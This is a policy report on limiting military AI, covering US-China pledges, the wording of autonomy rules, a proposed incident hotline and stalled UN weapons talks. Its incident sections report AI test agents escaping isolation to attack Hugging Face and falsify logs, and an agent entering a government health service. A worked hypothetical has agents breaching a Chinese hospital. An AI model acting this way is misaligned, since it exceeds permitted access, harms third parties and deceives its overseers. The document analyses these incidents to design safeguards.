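No candidate does well in every column. The nuclear pledge is the easiest to agree on because it requires so little, but it still allows AI to influence the advice that leaders receive. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for using AI to connect sensors and commanders includes nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore personally order a nuclear launch based on a warning compiled by software, and China could not see from outside how much the software had contributed.

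The pledge may still be worth having. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2024 experiments in which researchers put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. If the race for speed reaches nuclear command, a promise that requires almost no sacrifice today would begin to constrain both sides. The laser ban also required little sacrifice, but governments adopted it just as two products were about to reach buyers.

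A compute cap is the limit that China and the United States could check most easily, but also the one they are least likely to agree on. The limit would be a number, the facilities are large, and a few companies own most of the hardware, so a small group of governments could enforce it. But a cap would hold back civilian research along with military projects, and it would do nothing about a drone that runs on a cheap chip.

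Limits on autonomous weapons have wide support, but some of the states that would give up the most oppose binding rules. A month after the October vote at the UN, the United States and Russia opposed an immediate start to negotiations in Geneva, according to Anews. In June, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement. Two governments could agree on a rule between themselves, but the UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals may also acquire these weapons.

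Limits on cyberattacks would have to be written almost from scratch. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not apply to cyber capabilities.

Governments will give up something valuable only if they can see that their rival has done so too, and with AI the valuable part is often software, which is hard to inspect. They can instead limit a visible object linked to the capability they fear. Several Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about drone swarms could likewise ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Such a ban would be easier to monitor, but it would also prohibit the remotely piloted drones that the Pentagon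 wants to buy in large numbers.

Rules about visible behaviour are easier to verify. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules on how autonomous ships act near other vessels. Each navy could watch whether the other's ships obeyed, without knowing anything about the program that steers them. Such rules would be more promising than a ban on AI-run cyberattacks, but they would reduce only the danger of an unintended clash at sea.

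### How wording decides the content

Suppose an officer launches a drone over a front line, programmed to attack any vehicle whose radar signal matches that of an air-defence launcher. The drone searches 100 square kilometres for two hours and strikes the first match without a person approving the strike. A few words in an agreement can determine whether this is permitted.

Suppose an officer launches a drone that attacks a target no person has approved. A ban on "autonomous" weapons would forbid this drone under the usual definition, but a government could keep it by defining autonomous weapons as only those that nobody can switch off. A rule requiring "human involvement" would allow the drone because an officer decided to launch it. Almost any weapon would meet that requirement, since someone activates even the most independent machine.

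"Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard. States have not agreed on a definition, but supporters generally mean that a person understands what the weapon is likely to hit and can restrict where and for how long it operates. The drone might meet this standard over an empty desert but not over a town, where the officer cannot know who will be standing near the target. Because the drone is the same in both places, an inspector could not tell from examining it whether its owner was following the rule.

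A rule that covers only a "major military action" probably does not apply to a single drone. Yet the strike could start a war if the launcher belonged to a country that was not yet fighting, and the officer might realize only afterwards that the action was major. Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding, as The Straits Times quotes it, includes a broad and a narrow version of the rule. Human involvement in "any military decisions" that SI makes could mean that somebody must approve the drone's target, while a ban on autonomy in "major military actions" would not cover the drone.

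American policy uses another formula. The 2023 version of the Pentagon directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every case. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence law repeats the phrase without explaining what such judgement would look like.

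The draft would also require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a court could hold an officer responsible for a strike she could not have stopped. Even allies have not settled on one phrase. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners.

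Vague wording makes agreement easier because each side can sign and carry on with its existing programmes. But very precise wording can fail too. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915 German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters, and Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they describe a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change.

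Wording about purpose also leaves room for argument. Norinco advertised eye injuries in its leaflet, so its laser would have been hard to defend under the 1995 protocol. The American rifle laser was described as mainly targeting enemy optical equipment, so its defenders could have claimed that it was not "specifically designed" to blind soldiers. That claim would have been harder to make under an earlier Swedish draft, which also covered serious eye damage that was merely the "expected result" of using a laser against people. Negotiators can find such gaps before signing if each side applies the draft to the same list of existing weapons and they compare the answers.

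## Agreements between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing have not published a joint text on AI that anyone could test in this way. Each government issues its own summary of what the leaders discussed, and the summaries often differ. None of their commitments on AI is legally binding. How much they matter depends on how clearly each side has committed itself in public and whether it has assigned anyone to carry them out.

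### Geneva and Lima, 2024

China and the United States held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese ministry's account. Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, and it complained about American restrictions on its industry. The ministry's list of participants includes agencies for science, industry and internet regulation, but no defence ministry from either country. Neither government made any commitments, and no second round followed under Biden.

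Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published summaries, which makes it the firmest commitment on AI that the two countries have made to each other. It is still only a political statement, and it does not define control, provide a way to verify compliance or cover conventional weapons.

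### From Beijing to the White House, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters afterwards that they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", TAG24 reports. Guo and Bessent were both describing a promise to talk, but they described its purpose differently.

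The talks started in September as part of the trade negotiations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two set up the AI dialogue and held its first session during consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The US administration instead described the session planned for November as the inaugural one, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. "First session" can therefore refer to either meeting.

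After Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Washington calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In September, the two governments committed only to creating a channel and meeting again.

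Placing AI under the trade talks gives the issue two powerful sponsors but also exposes it to trade disputes, such as the one over the chip rule that Washington issued on 16 November. The talks are bilateral, so European governments do not take part.

Each side has since indicated what it wants to discuss. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing's aims appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue in November will discuss"), a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天. It calls for a shared scale of AI risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Its proposals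 for the incident channel are more demanding than anything Bessent has proposed in public.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

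Trump partly backed him up. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd, but neither phrase refers to military decisions.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader and less definite account. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This account does not say that Trump agreed, and it does not mention armed forces. Keeping AI "under human control" could just as well mean preventing a model from escaping its developer. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

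Bessent may still be right, since leaders sometimes agree on things that their officials leave out of the summary, and Beijing had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But he may also have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific rule. An American diplomat who later wants to hold China to that rule has no Chinese text to quote. Even the American version sets no procedure. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

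Washington could test the understanding with little effort by asking Beijing to repeat Bessent's sentence in its own summary of the next summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the G20 in Miami.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There appears to be no public confirmation that the planned session of the US-China AI dialogue took place. In September the Chinese commerce ministry had promised a session before the end of November, but by 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A few days later *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had settled on 27 November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for that month. The Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had presented as a chance to advance the dialogue, is not a substitute for the session, because a conversation between presidents does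 not decide who will answer an alert at night.

The session may have taken place on 27 November without publicity, or it may have been postponed. According to UDN, the agreed deadline is the fourth quarter of the year, so a meeting in December would still be on time.

The two armed forces have a separate channel, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to China's defence ministry, quoted by Global Times (2026), officers discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The ministry did not mention AI. Officers may have discussed it anyway, but they could not have worked on the Shenzhen understanding, which came more than two weeks later. That understanding concerns armed forces, yet only the trade negotiators have a public mandate to discuss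 AI. Adding the understanding to the working group's next agenda would at least bring it before people who know how military decisions are made.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators had time to work and nobody could mishear a word under pressure. Operators tested the line every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft and, without that message, might have thought that the United States was joining the Arab–Israeli war.

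A hotline doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. A hotline also doesn't ensure that the other side will answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

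The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated the behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at passing ships. It did not limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance between them. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, away from diplomats and the press.

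These rules held up fairly well because each captain could see whether the other was obeying them, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. They gave less protection against deliberate force. In February 1988, Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the American ships had the right to pass through Soviet waters.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other countries' forces. A captain who sees another ship manoeuvre strangely can radio its captain to ask about it, but an autonomous vessel may have nobody on board to answer. If the rules were agreed in advance, the captain would know what to expect. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous machines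 so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas.

Such an agreement would suit machines that operate near each other in the open. It would do little about software that enters a foreign network unseen, where the first problem is detecting the intrusion. The 1971 notification duty is a better model for such software.

### The Hugging Face breach

Washington and Beijing can plan the incident channel around a realistic case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, gives these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning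 and collaboration...* (August 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been Chinese, even a hotline that worked perfectly could have gone unused for nine days, because nobody in the United States knew there was anything to report.

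In June 2026, an AI agent from the US company OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

### Building the incident channel

A government cannot share information about AI incidents that its own companies haven't reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. American law requires little such reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to the victim of an incident.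 Since November 2025, operators of critical networks have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour.

Developers need a deadline in hours too, perhaps six after they suspect that one of their systems has entered someone else's network. They also need a reason to meet it. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reporting like that in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can often avoid a penalty. A similar rule would help with AI, because a company that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to investigate slowly.

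The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Triolo expects that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but a government that waits for proven harm will usually warn too late to prevent it.

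A workable compromise would use a test that depends only on what a developer can observe in the first hours. The test would be met if the developer's system has left the environment where it was supposed to stay and reached a network in the other country, and either that network provides an essential service or the developer can't confirm that the system has stopped. The test should not include intent, because that is the last thing anyone will establish.

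Each side would name a duty desk, open day and night, with technical staff who can read network logs and a political official who can authorise a message within an hour. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so it will usually be night in one of the capitals. Regular test messages would show whether the desks are staffed. The desks should also have direct access to the military working group and to the leaders' offices. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that leaders should make contact quickly if an incident involves the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical systems.

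The first message should be short enough to send before the facts are complete. At a minimum it would contain:

- the time of the intrusion and the network affected
- what the AI system appears to be doing, and whether it is still running
- how to stop it, such as internet addresses to block and passwords to cancel
- what the sender does not yet know
- a named contact and the time of the next update

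The message would not need to reveal how the model works or what the company was testing, and the governments could agree beforehand that sending it would not be an admission of legal liability.

The receiving desk would acknowledge the message within an hour and report what it sees on its own side. Both desks would preserve their logs, exchange updates at fixed times, and write a closing report within, say, 30 days. Officials could then discuss the year's cases together, as the two navies did. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control suits AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. Well-documented incidents would supply some of that data.

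Confidentiality is probably the hardest part. Governments that exchange honest alerts and replies reveal weaknesses to a rival, such as which safeguards failed or which hospital runs outdated software. Either government might pass these details to its hackers, and a promise not to do so would be almost impossible to check. It is safest to share little. Chan proposes starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The desks could restrict urgent messages to what the victim needs to protect itself and leave the causes for the closing report, after the developer has fixed the fault.

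### A Chinese hospital at hours 1, 12 and 48

Suppose a Californian company is testing several hundred agents on simulated targets, and a configuration error connects them to the internet. At 9.40 in the morning in Beijing, which is early evening in California, some of them use a stolen password to enter the network of a large Chinese hospital.

| | The company and Washington | The hospital and Beijing | What a warning could do |
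|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Monitoring software records unusual traffic, but most engineers have gone home. Washington knows nothing. | A technician notices failed logins from an American cloud provider. Hospitals see these every day. | Nothing. Nobody in the United States knows there is anything to report. |
| Hour 12 | An engineer on night duty stopped the test 90 minutes ago and found the hospital's address in the records. Some agents may still be running elsewhere. | Laboratory results no longer reach the wards, and the hospital is turning ambulances away. Investigators have found falsified logs and suspect an intelligence service. | It could help the hospital shut the agents out, and explain the false logs before Beijing settles on its own explanation. |
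| Hour 48 | The company has confirmed that every agent has stopped and has reconstructed most of the intrusion. | Investigators have traced the attack to the company's servers. If no warning came earlier, Beijing may have accused Washington in public or ordered retaliation. | It could speed up repairs. Beijing will find it hard to withdraw an accusation. |

At hour 12 the American desk could send something like this:

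> At 9.40 Beijing time today, an American company's AI system entered the network of the hospital named below. We believe this was an accident. The company stopped the test at 20.10, but some agents may still be active. Please block the attached addresses and cancel the attached passwords. We do not know whether the system copied patient records. We will send the next update at 00.00 Beijing time.

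The warning is most useful in a case like this, because the hospital can act on it within minutes and its staff can check the addresses against their own records. If the company took nine days to recognise its agents, as OpenAI did in July, the message would arrive after Beijing had decided how to respond. Faster detection inside companies may therefore improve the channel more than a faster line between capitals would.

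Beijing may also read the message in time and not believe it. Accurate technical details don't settle the matter, because a spy who carried out the attack would know them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any message Beijing considers it 60 per cent likely that the US government ordered the intrusion. It expects Washington to send a warning within 12 hours in 80 per cent of genuine accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. Once a warning arrives, the probability of a deliberate attack is

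0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36 per cent.

That is an improvement, but it is hardly reassuring while ambulances are being turned away. The message is more convincing if it includes something a real attacker would not want to give up, such as every password and hidden entry point still in use. If Beijing thinks that only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks would come with such a message, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls to about 9 per cent.

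If 12 hours pass without a warning, the probability of a deliberate attack rises, on the same numbers, from 60 to 84 per cent. An incident channel can thus make an accident look more like an attack when the developer is slow to notice it. The governments could reduce this danger by telling each other honestly how long their companies take to detect such accidents, and by letting the victim's desk ask the first question. Two or three hours in, a Chinese query about strange traffic from an American cloud provider might help the developer find its runaway agents sooner than its own monitoring would.

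If the same accident happened in reverse, and a Chinese company's agents entered an American hospital by mistake, the explanation would meet similar suspicion. A Chinese official would have to send it to Bessent's side of the dialogue. Frudd reports that on the day Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding, he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models.

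## Multilateral talks and declarations

No other government takes part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, though many have reason to fear the weapons the two are developing. Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have pursued it mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, where they need the consent of the states they most want to restrain. UN General Assembly resolutions and voluntary declarations can be adopted without those states' consent, but they don't oblige anyone to give up a weapon.

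### How one state can block the CCW

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard. A government that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes unless one of them objects. Russia can therefore block a protocol on autonomous weapons, even though it would be free not to join it.

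The CCW's consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Some of them would probably leave if others could outvote them on weapons they consider vital. Consensus can also produce real bans, as it did on blinding lasers once Washington dropped its opposition. But a government that is happy with existing law can block changes without allies or arguments, and wait while the others offer concessions.

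The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their Review Conference in December 2021, they agreed to continue talking but not to start negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later more than 70 held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

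The experts agreed on a non-binding text in early September 2026. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a breakthrough, but American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, they removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. Two months later Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision. The deleted requirement was one of the few multilateral provisions that would have put this into practice.

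### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on a sixth protocol. Negotiators would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft the same year. The proposal left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who would build on the September text, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for drafting the mandate, offered a slower version with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States instead wanted to spend five years writing voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

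The conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, spoke only at the end. No other state supported this demand, but Russia's objection alone was enough to block the agenda, and the president adjourned the session.

Magnus Løvold followed the drafting for the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for Lex International, a legal organisation that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, the wording changed as follows:

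| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 | This was Schialer's starting point. |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Delegates now disputed both the task and its product. |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", chiefly to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate". |
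| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The product no longer had to be a protocol. |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared, along with the word "negotiate". |

The conference adopted the final version shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Over the next two years, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol, Anews reports. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak.

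The change of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument. The experts have to agree on the instrument by consensus, and the parties then have to agree by consensus to make it binding, so a state that opposes binding rules will have at least two more opportunities to stop them.

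Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and still wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate", as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch noted during the conference that states have negotiated treaties in 15 months. Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than another round of discussion, because it requires the experts to produce something, but campaigners have good reason to doubt that the result will be binding.

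### Who blocked a treaty?

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("The killer robots are already here"), diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of stalling in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept.

The two accounts are compatible. The United States and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, and the United States helped to weaken the text from September onwards. In the final hours, it was Russia that refused to accept even the weakened version. Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would permit any negotiations. Russia therefore blocked the last compromise, but its agreement that Saturday would not have produced a treaty mandate, because the text it rejected at 2.00 already left open whether the rules would be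 binding, partly to satisfy Washington.

The positions of France and Germany are harder to determine. According to IBTimes UK, the American broadcaster NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Guardian grouped them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as arms developers that preferred a non-binding agreement, but in the same report described European states in general as supporting or open to a new protocol. Perhaps the two countries were willing to negotiate a protocol but would have accepted a non-binding agreement.

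Reports also differ on how many countries are in favour, mostly because people are counting different things. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots finds that 130 countries worldwide support a legally binding instrument and only about a dozen oppose it. Halfway through the conference, the coalition counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which fits the figure of about 100 in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The ICRC's figure of 163 comes from a vote in New York on a resolution that called for negotiations on "an instrument". A government could vote for that and still prefer guidelines, so 163 overstates the support for a treaty.

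### What China would ban

China was among the countries that told the conference they supported a new protocol or were open to one, Antena 3 reports. This puts Beijing closer to the majority than to Washington, but its idea of what to prohibit is unusually narrow. In a working paper for the CCW's experts in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

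- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It carries out its task regardless of conditions or targets, so its effects are indiscriminate.
- It learns from its surroundings and may develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

China apparently meant that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. Few armies would want such a weapon, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon can be highly autonomous and still be acceptable as long as people keep control of it and can suspend it at any time. A drone that hunts for air-defence radars and picks its own target would be acceptable if its operator could call it back. China could therefore sign a protocol on these terms and keep nearly everything its armed forces have asked suppliers for.

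The requirement that somebody can always stop the weapon may be stricter than it looks. Nobody can call back a drone that continues its mission after the enemy jams its radio link. If Beijing considers such a drone unstoppable, its definition would cover a weapon that both countries want. If it considers the drone acceptable because the operator could have stopped it before the jamming began, the definition covers almost nothing. The expert group could ask the Chinese delegation which interpretation it intends. The answer would also help American negotiators understand what Xi meant by human control in Shenzhen.

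### Votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no government can block a resolution on its own. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China either supported it, abstained or did not vote.

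The United States has changed sides on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on them, while Russia voted against and China abstained. Since then, the Trump administration has made deploying such weapons rapidly a national goal. China, whose vote used to attract more attention, can now let the United States and Russia take the blame for the deadlock.

In 2025 the First Committee approved two other resolutions that go beyond autonomous weapons. One, on AI in the military domain, passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

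The nuclear resolution had much less support, despite the pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima. The United States could vote against it without contradicting that pledge, which concerned only the decision to launch, because nuclear command covers much more. But the American vote hardly suggests that Washington wants to build on the pledge.

### Declarations that governments can sign

According to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, policymakers have paid more attention since 2023 to military AI in general, including software that only advises commanders. Governments have addressed it mostly through voluntary statements, which are quicker to adopt than treaties because they need no ratification and reluctant states can stay out.

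The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Countries that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a provision for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Washington removed it before publishing the final text in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies or partners, but China and Russia had not.

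The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to a wider group of countries. Support from the two leading powers has shrunk at each summit:

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Signed | Did not sign |
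| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The text presented in A Coruña emphasised human control, clear lines of command and risk assessment, BTW Media reports. It drew on the work of an expert commission that wanted to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma" for the reluctance to sign, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

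Brekelmans' explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a voluntary statement would not have stopped a government from changing course if its rival cheated. The US government had also become hostile to international rules on AI in general. More fundamentally, these statements do little to reduce mistrust. A signature reassures a rival only if breaking the promise would harm the signatory, or if the rival can check whether the signatory is keeping it. None of the REAIM texts provides for inspections.

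China did not endorse the Seoul document, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed nearly the same principle with Biden in Lima. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the document, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington, from which it could hope for something in return. American negotiators should therefore not assume that a principle is unacceptable to China just because China declined to endorse it at a conference of 90 countries.

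China created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier in Shanghai, where its headquarters is planned, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Its stated purpose is to help countries cooperate on developing AI, coordinate their rules and narrow the gap between rich and poor. The agenda covers civilian AI, and Li's proposal contained no limits on weapons or armed forces. The organisation could still affect the rivalry by persuading developing countries to adopt Chinese technology and technical standards. It is unlikely to restrain the race itself, because the Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI and would hardly accept it from a body based in China.

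### The landmine precedent

After the Geneva conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners reached a similar conclusion in 2021. A few powerful countries were blocking a majority, and Amnesty International UK compared this to the conditions that led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

The landmine treaty came about because CCW members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996 but would not ban them. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. The negotiators in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, so no single state could block it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

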